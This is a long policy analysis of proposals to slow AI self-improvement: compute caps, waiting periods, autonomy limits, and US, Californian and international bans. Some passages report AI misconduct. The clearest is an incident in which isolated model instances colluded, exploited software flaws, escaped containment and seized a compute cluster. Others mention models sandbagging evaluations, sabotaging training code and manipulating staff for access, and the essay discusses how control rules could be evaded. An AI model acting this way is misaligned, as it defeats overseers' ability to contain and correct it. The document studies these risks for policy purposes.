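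Amodei's case against Anthropic adopting a 60-day wait alone is stronger the longer the commitment would last. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the speeds in the first example are roughly right, a single 60-day wait would set Anthropic back about 12 days, and it could still sell the new model in the meantime. That seems manageable for a company that has just postponed a whole generation of models by six weeks, and whose shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay. But keeping the rule until superintelligence would set Anthropic back 126 days on Gould and Bostock's estimate, which is probably enough to lose the lead. Anthropic could adopt the 60-day wait for its next model only, and decide about later models once it knew whether Congress or its competitors had followed.

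## Caps on computing power, running copies and autonomy

A cap lets a company use its newest model for AI research from the first day, but limits how much. Most of the detailed proposals limit computing power. A rule could also limit how many copies of a model work at once, or what they may do without a person's approval, but these ideas are much less developed.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

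The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI research. The paper sets out four options. It recommends starting with the simplest and moving towards rules that work better but are harder to run. It also recommends choosing either the minimum shares or the older-model rule, not both.

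| Option | The limit | What auditors check | What the authors expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No improvement of frontier models, for example because all computing power must serve customers | That no research or training is running | A stopgap until more precise rules are ready |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving models | What the company's chips are doing, and how capable its models are | More time, mostly while models are still fairly weak |
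| Older models only | AI research may use only models trained at least nine months ago | Which models are helping with AI research | Faster progress than under minimum shares at first, and slower progress later |
| Risk limit | For example, less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The danger from everything the company plans to do | The best results if assessors are competent and independent, and poor ones if they aren't |

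The customer share of computing power pays for itself, since companies earn money by running existing models for outsiders. But a company could cheat by having a colluding customer use that share to generate training data and send it back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to train on customer data or to buy AI-generated data from outside. Embedded evaluators from the government or an independent organisation would check that the customers were real. If the penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might suffice.

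A company would have to publish the results of research done under the safety share, and nearly all of the code, because a regulator probably could not reliably tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. If the company used the safety share to improve its models, it would pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's real production code, since publishing it would reveal trade secrets. Their work would then be less relevant.

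For this reason, the proposal would start with a safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went into improving models, and raise it once the publication rules worked. The projections assume that a 25% safety share would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so a company nominally limited to 5% for capabilities research would in effect have 10%.

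The older-model rule is a very long waiting period. Another version, which elifland and romeo call a freeze, sets a fixed ceiling, so companies could do AI research only with models below a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike a nine-month rule, a freeze doesn't let companies use better models as time passes, so the AI Futures Project thinks a single country could sustain one only if the ceiling were fairly high. A company might also train a model to do badly on the test. Auditors could check for this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities.

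Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested another kind of capability cap, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this a good idea but weaker than the alternatives. One problem is that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text and so appear less advanced than it was. Perplexity also misses advances made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges.

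Under the risk limit, several outside assessors would forecast the danger from each company over a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their forecasts. In the proposal's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The takeoff runs from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. By the proposal's estimate, the rule might lower the chance of takeover to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

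The right monthly risk limit depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. If the rule stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the total would rise to about 60%, so the regulator would have to lower the monthly limit to benefit from the extra time. The group considers even 1% enormously high; US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. In August the group still thought a risk limit would be the ideal rule if governments could run it well, but it now opposes relying on safety cases to slow development, as Westover's essay explains.

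### How much a research cap would slow progress

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler version of the minimum shares, which limits only the computing power a company spends on making models more capable. Their 15% cap would cover experiments, training, data generation and the AI agents that help with any of these. In their example of a company under no cap, this work takes 64% of computing power and serving customers takes 19%.

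Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean would also require the company to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had counted as unrelated to capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases against the cap, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI progress.

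The 15% cap would leave the company in the example with a little under a quarter of its previous research computing. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. If the company kept all its labour and lost only computing power for experiments, progress would fall to about 52% of its previous rate. But AI labour runs on the capped chips too, and if labour fell in the same proportion as computing power, progress would fall to 23%. The cap would therefore slow research more as AI takes over more of the work from people. Companies would presumably limit the slowdown by dropping their least useful experiments first.

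This slowdown would be temporary, because companies keep buying chips and 15% of a much larger total eventually equals the old research budget. If that total grew 180% a year, as ronbodkin assumes in a model of AI progress, the company in the example would be back to its old budget after about 17 months. Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of a year. They doubt that even this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put a more durable system in place.

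Slowing the growth of computing power could have a longer-lasting effect. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that computing power and models' time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They assume that algorithms improve because companies run more experiments, and that computing power, not labour, limits how many they can run. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power would eventually halve the growth rate of time horizons. When they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizons rose fairly regularly with training computing power, though the gains seemed to level off at the high end.

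However, their result excludes what most worries supporters of a cap, the possibility that AI labour speeds up research without a matching increase in chips. METR has since found time horizons doubling about twice as fast as in the original data, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. A strictly proportional rule fits these findings only if computing power for experiments grew much faster.

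A cap on computing power also does little to stop ideas that need little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power needed to develop them. Barnett doubts that caps would be enough on their own. Among the improvements that needed substantial computing power, the amount needed doubled each year. A fixed cap would therefore block more of this kind of work over time, but researchers or AI agents could keep working on ideas that stay under the cap.

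### The Institute for Progress's conditional scheme

The AI Futures Project would impose its computing caps whether or not anyone had found a particular danger. Lifland calls such rules unconditional and gives a 10% cap throughout the takeoff as an example. A conditional rule restricts research only if, for example, a risk assessment has a bad result or a model reaches a capability threshold.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed a conditional scheme in 2026. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research. It could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, make models safer or strengthen society's defences, for example against cyberattacks.

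IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work out the details in guidelines, with advice from AI companies and outside experts. It suggests that a threshold might be a certain rate of improvement on difficult reasoning tests, an AI system's discovery of an efficient way to break widely used encryption, or a series of incidents in which misaligned models caused a certain amount of harm. IFP says these are illustrations, not proposals. It doesn't think today's automation justifies moving resources, and it thinks the guidelines would be useful mainly because they would get government and industry to plan ahead.

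The scheme would have few downsides if the dangers never materialised. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve might also all support the scheme, because those who expect slow progress don't expect the thresholds to matter. Even after a company crossed a threshold, IFP would allow much faster progress than today's. It mainly wants to prevent a leap as big as Claude Mythos from happening every day.

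The thresholds would give different amounts of warning. One based on the rate of improvement could take effect before a dangerous model existed, but one based on broken encryption or actual harm would take effect only afterwards. And since the scheme relies on incentives, a company could continue if it valued faster research enough. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks the whole debate suffers from this lack of detail. Leicht argues that it is much easier to favour pacing AI than to defend any particular way of doing it, and that if nobody works out good mechanisms now, policymakers may adopt a flawed one in a hurry.

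### Caps on running copies

A government could also limit how many copies of a model do AI research at once. No one seems to have worked out this idea in detail yet. The AI Futures Project's long list of things a rule could target includes computing power, measured capabilities and the number of human researchers, but not the number of running copies.

A simple formula shows what such a cap would and wouldn't control:

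effective research labour = copies × speed × quality

Speed is how much work each copy does in an hour, and quality is how much that work is worth, both compared with a reference model. Suppose a law allows 10,000 copies, about the number of agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

| Model | Copies | Speed | Quality | Effective research labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
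| Runs three times as fast | 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Also does work worth 1.5 times as much | 10,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 45,000 |
| Same model, under a cap reduced to compensate | About 2,200 | 3 | 1.5 | About 10,000 |

A company under a cap on copies could legally triple its research labour by making each copy run three times as fast. By Tadepalli's formula, this would make progress about 1.8 times as fast if computing power for experiments stayed the same. That computing power might grow, though, because the cap doesn't limit experiments and the company could use any spare chips to run more of them.

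Multiplying the three numbers is a simplification. If a project needs one very good idea, 10,000 mediocre researchers may achieve less than 1,000 excellent ones. Counting copies is also difficult, since a single set of weights on a server can handle many tasks at once, and one agent can start several others. A regulator might have to count tasks in progress, but companies could then combine many small tasks into a few large ones.

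A cap on computing power avoids some of these problems because more copies and faster copies both need more chips. But the cap becomes less restrictive as each unit of AI work requires less computing power. If better software halves that requirement, a company can run twice as much AI labour with the same computing power, and the regulator would have to halve the cap to keep the amount of labour constant.

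These savings could be large. IFP writes that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a company held to a fixed amount of computing power could next year train a model that would take ten times as much today. The cap should slow this improvement, because the company needs experiments to find better methods, but the company could still learn from research published elsewhere. A limit set as a percentage also loosens as the company's total computing power grows. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure how capable models are becoming and tighten these limits if progress is still too fast.

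### Limits on autonomy and permissions

Limits on autonomy would control how long an AI research agent may work unattended, which decisions need a person's approval, and what the agent may access or change. IFP's guidelines would specify how much human oversight automated research needs, but IFP does not say how many hours an agent could work unattended or which decisions would need approval.

A time limit might require an agent to stop after eight hours and wait until somebody has checked its work. Like a cap on the number of copies, this limit becomes less strict as models speed up, because an agent that is three times as fast does three times as much before the check. A company could also end the session on time and immediately start another with the same notes. A better rule would probably limit the computing power an agent can use, or the number of important actions it can take, between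 checks.

Requiring approval can also limit how many agents a company runs. If 10,000 agents each asked for one approval a day, and a careful review took 15 minutes, the company would need more than 300 people reviewing requests eight hours a day. It could run fewer agents, require approval only for the most important decisions, or let people approve requests without reading them properly. A law would have to rule out careless approvals, which is hard because they look the same in the records as careful ones.

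ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, models a stricter requirement, under which people must understand the research and remain accountable for it. Researchers in the model divide their time between carrying out experiments, judging the results and overseeing agents, and the requirement gives them more to do. Unlike the computing power needed for a task, the time a person needs to understand a result doesn't fall when software becomes more efficient, so this limit should last longer than a computing cap.

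How much the requirement would slow research depends on how much people would still contribute without it. ronbodkin thinks the hardest skill for AI to learn may be judging whether a better test score reflects something of real value. If AI learns this slowly, the model without pacing predicts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029, or in June 2027 if AI learns it as fast as other research skills. People would have to stay closely involved in the slower case anyway, so requiring them to understand the work would slow research less. In the faster case, the requirement could be one of the main things holding research back.

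*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, sets out limits on access in more detail. It concentrates on three things that companies and governments can control now, because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. These are the deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (the tools and resources through which it can affect the world) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with those tools and resources). The playbook names AI research, alongside the military and critical infrastructure, as an example of a context that may be high-stakes.

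Suppose a company wants an agent to repair a crashed training run. The agent's affordances might be a code editor and a tool for starting jobs. Its permissions could let it change only the code for that run and restart only that job, and bar it from editing the monitoring software. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task requires. Stix and colleagues would first ask whether the agent needs each tool, and then consider everything the agent could do with it. They also warn that future models might manipulate staff into giving them more access.

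Permissions make an agent less dangerous but don't necessarily slow it down, since one restricted to small experiments could still find a much better training method. Permissions work only if the company's software enforces them, even against many agents acting together. IFP describes how this enforcement failed in the 2026 hacking incident involving Hugging Face. Instances of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared flaws they had found in the surrounding software, escaped their isolated environments and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster. Checking each agent's permissions separately would not have shown what the group could do.

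### Caps compared with waiting periods

A computing cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, but according to the AI Futures Project, a cap set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous but can also help more with safety research. The nine-month rule comes closer to this because a waiting period holds developers back more when models are improving quickly. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may also find the rule easier to accept, since they would expect it to hold developers back only a little.

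A cap lets a company put an untested model to work on its successor at once, and the model would need only a tiny fraction of the permitted computing power to sabotage a few lines of training code. A long waiting period delays that work until evaluators have had time to study the model. Customers would also probably get the model before the company's own AI researchers, which would give the public more time to respond to new abilities.

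On the other hand, a cap on research computing is better at preventing what Lifland calls a software overhang, a stock of unused methods, because it slows the discovery of new methods. A rule that delays only training runs lets these methods build up. They could produce a sudden burst of progress when training resumes, and spies could steal them in the meantime. However, a cap creates a different overhang, because a company could move chips from customers back to research as soon as the cap ended.

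By November, elifland and romeo slightly preferred caps, though ideally they would use both rules. The group's August plan had advised choosing one, but using both makes sense because each rule covers the other's weaknesses.

### China, company profits and the cost to customers

The most common objection to slowing American companies is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the US lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It argues that the US could slow down, let part of its lead shrink, and speed up again if China came close to catching up. American companies could also improve their security in the meantime, so that less of their work ended up in China.

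Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. A rough calculation suggests how strict a cap could be before the US had less computing power for research than China. If China has one unit of computing power and uses 64% of it to improve models, as in Larsen and Dean's example, it has 0.64 units for research. The US has nine units, so a 15% cap would leave it 1.35 for research, about twice China's amount, while a 5% cap would leave it 0.45, less than China's. These national totals include chips that no frontier developer controls. China might also pool its computing power while American companies continued to divide theirs, an objection that Parrack considers.

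Leading AI companies might also benefit from a cap. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that their calls for pacing may be sincere, but points out that it would give them time to deal with imbalances created by their models' rapid progress. Minimum customer shares would push them towards the part of the business that earns revenue, and a rule that applied to everyone would spare each company some of the cost of racing the others. A cap may still be a good idea, but companies' support for one is weak evidence that it would be strict.

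Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether safety requires taking computing power from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

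If this is right, a government could get nearly all the benefit by requiring more safety research and leaving capability research alone, which is almost the opposite of Larsen and Dean's proposal. But the model sets a deadline for every new capability, so it excludes any rule that would hold back AI progress for many years. It also assumes that more safety research reliably lowers the risk. Supporters of a long slowdown doubt that extra computing power can produce the necessary understanding in the time available.

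## Bills that would ban self-improving AI until safeguards exist

In late 2026, American lawmakers proposed three measures that would ban self-improving AI until the government has rules in place. Caps and waiting periods, by contrast, let a company use its newest model for some AI research, or for all of it after a delay. Two of the proposed bans are federal, and the third is part of a package in California. They differ considerably in what they forbid and in what would end the ban.

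### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, described the Human Control Over AI Act to CNBC in September 2026. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity.

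Once the guardrails were ready, a company would still need the agency's approval, so the ban would become an approval requirement. The same new agency would write the safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and audit companies through independent auditors working inside them.

This wording leaves the scope of the ban uncertain. If it covers only models that improve themselves without human involvement, companies could continue much as they do now, since people at OpenAI and Anthropic still set the research priorities. If it covers any use of a model to build a better one, every leading developer would have to stop a large part of its daily work.

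The criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to individuals who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Whether they would apply to someone who ran forbidden research inside a company may therefore depend on whether "deploy" includes internal use. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

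Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls the ban temporary, but its end would depend on government action rather than a set date. At the end of September, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill.

### Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on less capable systems. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter, which works much like a licence.

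The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The Next Web's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the later bill text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The later definition is narrower, and probably had to be, because models already match skilled people on many coding and optimisation tasks. Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its performance on other tasks.

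The pause would begin at once and apply to advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, without anyone having to certify that any particular model was safe. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

The charter matters for internal use because the other checks might not cover such use. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before public deployment. A company that never released its best research model might not need that approval. The department would then have to use the charter, or its review of the plans, to control what the model did in the laboratory.

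Reports differ on whether the bill would also ban self-modification. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. According to The Next Web, the sponsors' summary describes self-modification as a warning sign. A ban would be far stricter because it might cover existing systems. Current models can deceive people in tests, and a coding agent might be able to edit the software that runs it.

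Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. These penalties are severe enough to deter even a very rich company, but prosecutors and judges might hesitate to use them unless a violation was flagrant.

Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggests that even if the effort fails, it shows that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

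### The California package

California legislators introduced their bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed the moratorium. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes it as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology, but gives no end date, condition for lifting it or penalty. Another of his bills would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. These evaluators come from an earlier law, probably McNerney's SB 813. *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial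 Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the senator's office, describes that bill as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. If the evaluators also had to certify that the moratorium could end, California would need much less time to prepare than a federal department starting from nothing.

The other main bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would restrict self-improving AI rather than ban it. Josh Becker, also a Democratic state senator, wrote it with the backing of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power companies could use for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. California's Office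 of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every three months, and independent evaluators would check monthly reports on how each company divided its computing power.

The next day's article in The San Francisco Focal gives the office a more conditional role. It could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, or delay the internal deployment of new models. In the first account, by contrast, the limits would apply from the start.

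Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, without naming them. The burden would fall on the companies most able to bear it. But a sixth company could use its models freely until it overtook one of the five, and by then it might have a model that the rule should have covered months earlier.

California's political leaders seem fairly receptive. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. That is much narrower than the activity Becker's bill would cap. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Even so, an ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect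 on 1 January 2028, nearly 13 months after these bills were introduced. The legislature can avoid this delay only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The proposed halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

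The agreement would regulate training by its size:

| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the training computing power that triggers Sanders and Casar's pause. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum to train. People could still use existing models, but nobody could train another with that much computing power.

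Better algorithms would let companies train more capable models below the limit, so the agreement would also restrict research. It would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make violations harder to detect, whether a person or a model did it. Khanna's ban, by contrast, restricts a model's part in improving AI, so a person could still invent a better training algorithm without a model's help.

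Because the countries involved don't trust each other, the agreement relies heavily on verification. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what companies did with them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

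An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running nonstop at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They could reach 10²², where the approval requirement begins, in about a week. The chip limit would therefore make a hidden training run above the maximum slow and difficult, but it would do little to stop smaller unauthorised runs.

Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They wanted to stop progress before AI could automate AI research. In the year since, AI has taken over much more of that research, and better methods have presumably made the permitted training runs more dangerous. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could change the thresholds. Relaxing a threshold would probably require both countries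 to agree, so either could keep the halt in place.

### ControlAI's licences and prohibitions

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue licences. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes one licence for training models with more than 10²⁵ operations, another for large data centres, and a third for applications built on licensed models. Applications that add no significant capabilities would get their licence automatically.

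The data centre licence would cover facilities that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100 H100s. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than three years. The regulator would therefore know about many data centres too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, which would help it notice a company dividing a large run among several of them.

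Some capabilities would be prohibited even for licensed companies. One prohibition, "No AIs Improving AIs", would forbid the use of one AI system to build or upgrade another, especially one that people did not write directly. Another forbids systems without a safety case. The regulator could withdraw the licences of a developer that broke a prohibition, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

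ControlAI's prohibition on AIs improving AIs has no stated condition for lifting it. An AI Safety Board would define the key capabilities for licensing and might be able to narrow the prohibition, but a company couldn't get an exemption just by presenting a good safety case. Taken literally, the rule would also cover most of what research agents do today. For example, Claude would have to stop writing Anthropic's training code, even if a person checked every line.

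### How a conditional ban differs from a licence

A conditional ban and a licence differ mainly in what companies may do before the regulator is operating, and in who has to act to change that. Once the regulator is operating, the two can look identical, because a company may need approval before it starts under either one.

| What happens | Under a licensing law | Under a ban with a release condition |
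|---|---|---|
| The law takes effect before the agency has any rules | Existing research often continues until the licensing duty begins | Research stops |
| One company has strong evidence that its use is safe | It can apply, and the agency judges its case | It waits for the general condition, however good its evidence |
| The agency sets a weak standard | Companies get licences easily | The ban ends and the weak standard replaces it |
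| The agency never sets a standard | The duty may never begin, or companies may have no way to qualify | The ban continues until the legislature changes the law |

A licence requires the applicant to show that a particular use meets the standard. Under a ban that lasts until safeguards exist, a company can't make that case until there is a standard to meet. Khanna's bill would then also require the company to convince the agency. Sanders and Casar's pause would not, because it ends when the department has staff and rules. Their permanent ban is stricter than both, since only Congress could lift it.

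If a licensing law's duties begin only when the rules are ready, a company that dislikes regulation benefits when the agency is slow. Starting with a ban would give the same company a reason to want the rules finished as soon as possible. This is probably the best practical argument for these bills in a country whose president opposes strong regulation, because even a hostile administration would need to set up the regulator if it wanted research to resume. But it could set up a weak regulator and write minimal rules just to end the ban.

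New agencies take time to set up, even when Congress supports them. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and got its first director only in January 2012, after senators had blocked the appointment. A similar dispute could extend a pause that ends only when the department is "fully staffed", even if nobody has decided that a longer pause is wise.

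A release condition can also go unmet for much longer. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. More than 40 years later, the condition was still unmet, so the law had much the same effect on new plants as a permanent ban. A ban on self-improving AI could work the same way if its condition were a reliable method of aligning very capable models and researchers never found one. Supporters would reply that research should stay on hold in that case.

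Some conditions are even harder to meet because they require another law. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which the U.S. Senate referred to a committee in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from AI. Khanna's bill would instead let an agency decide without another vote in Congress.

A legislature could set a deadline to keep the agency from delaying indefinitely. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, for example, would give the responsible secretary 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. The legislature would also have to specify whether the ban ends automatically if the agency misses the deadline. If so, opponents could end the ban by obstructing the agency. Otherwise, they could only ask a court or the legislature to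 force a decision.

### The case for starting with a ban

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their models and won't stop voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the Hugging Face incident, which involved more than 1,000 agents, and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models got into other organisations' systems.

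These are serious failures, but a narrow ban on self-improvement might not have prevented them. OpenAI's models broke out during a test of their hacking abilities, and testing would presumably continue under Khanna's bill. Sanders and Casar's pause would do more, because it would stop the development of new models of that size. Khanna's proposed standards for isolated test environments would address the problem more directly than either the ban or the pause.

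Sanders's office also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic once promised to pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That claim was already too strong when the office published it on 3 September, because OpenAI had announced a two-week halt to some of its training in August. But Anthropic had removed its unilateral promise from its policy in February, which supports the argument that companies can abandon such commitments when they become inconvenient.

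Some people inside the companies support the bill. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take the gamble. Another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These supporters know the technology well, but their endorsements don't show how common their view is.

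### China, new regulators and milder alternatives

President Trump presents AI as a race with China, and Roll Call quotes him saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project later estimated about a year. The pause would last longer than either estimate if a new department took as long to get its first director as the consumer bureau did.

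Both federal bills would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls to hold other countries back. But their bans would begin before any agreement existed, and the conditions for lifting them depend on American rules, regardless of what China does. Congress could reduce the risk of China catching up during a ban by letting the ban end early if China came close, but that would weaken the ban just when it was hardest to keep.

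Another objection is that a new AI regulator is unnecessary. Forkast reports that in September 2026 the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating AI-specific regulators and favour existing rules for each sector. This approach makes sense for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can assess, but is less convincing for AI research inside a company, because no existing sector regulator is responsible for deciding when a new model may help build its successor. Casar says that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk.

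Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". One milder option is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the federal government track AI self-improvement without restricting it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to the July open letter from AI company employees. Pat Harrigan, a co-sponsor, wants the government to understand the trend "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it".

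Monitoring would give an agency some of the evidence it needs to write a sensible standard, and a ban would be easier to end if that work had already begun. But a government that only monitored could see the danger growing and have no power to intervene while Congress spent months debating a response.

The dispute also concerns the benefits a ban would postpone. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Casar is more optimistic, and expects the bill to leave many AI systems alone and still allow medical breakthroughs. That is plausible for breakthroughs that rely on specialised tools or existing models. It is less certain for discoveries that need a more capable general model, and the permanent ban might rule some of those out altogether.

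## Deciding what counts as using AI for AI research

Any ban, cap, waiting period or licence needs a definition of the work it restricts. This definition is hard to write because AI companies use models for many things that affect the next model. Amodei's November essay, in a passage that Häggström quotes, describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a future model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding.

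Amodei wants "a principled way to draw a line" between these extremes, and suggests the waiting period as one. But a waiting period restricts models based on how new they are, rather than on the type of work they do. For 60 to 90 days, a new model couldn't do even the chip work that Amodei calls mundane, if that work made future frontier models more capable. After that, it could do any work on the spectrum that no other rule prevented.

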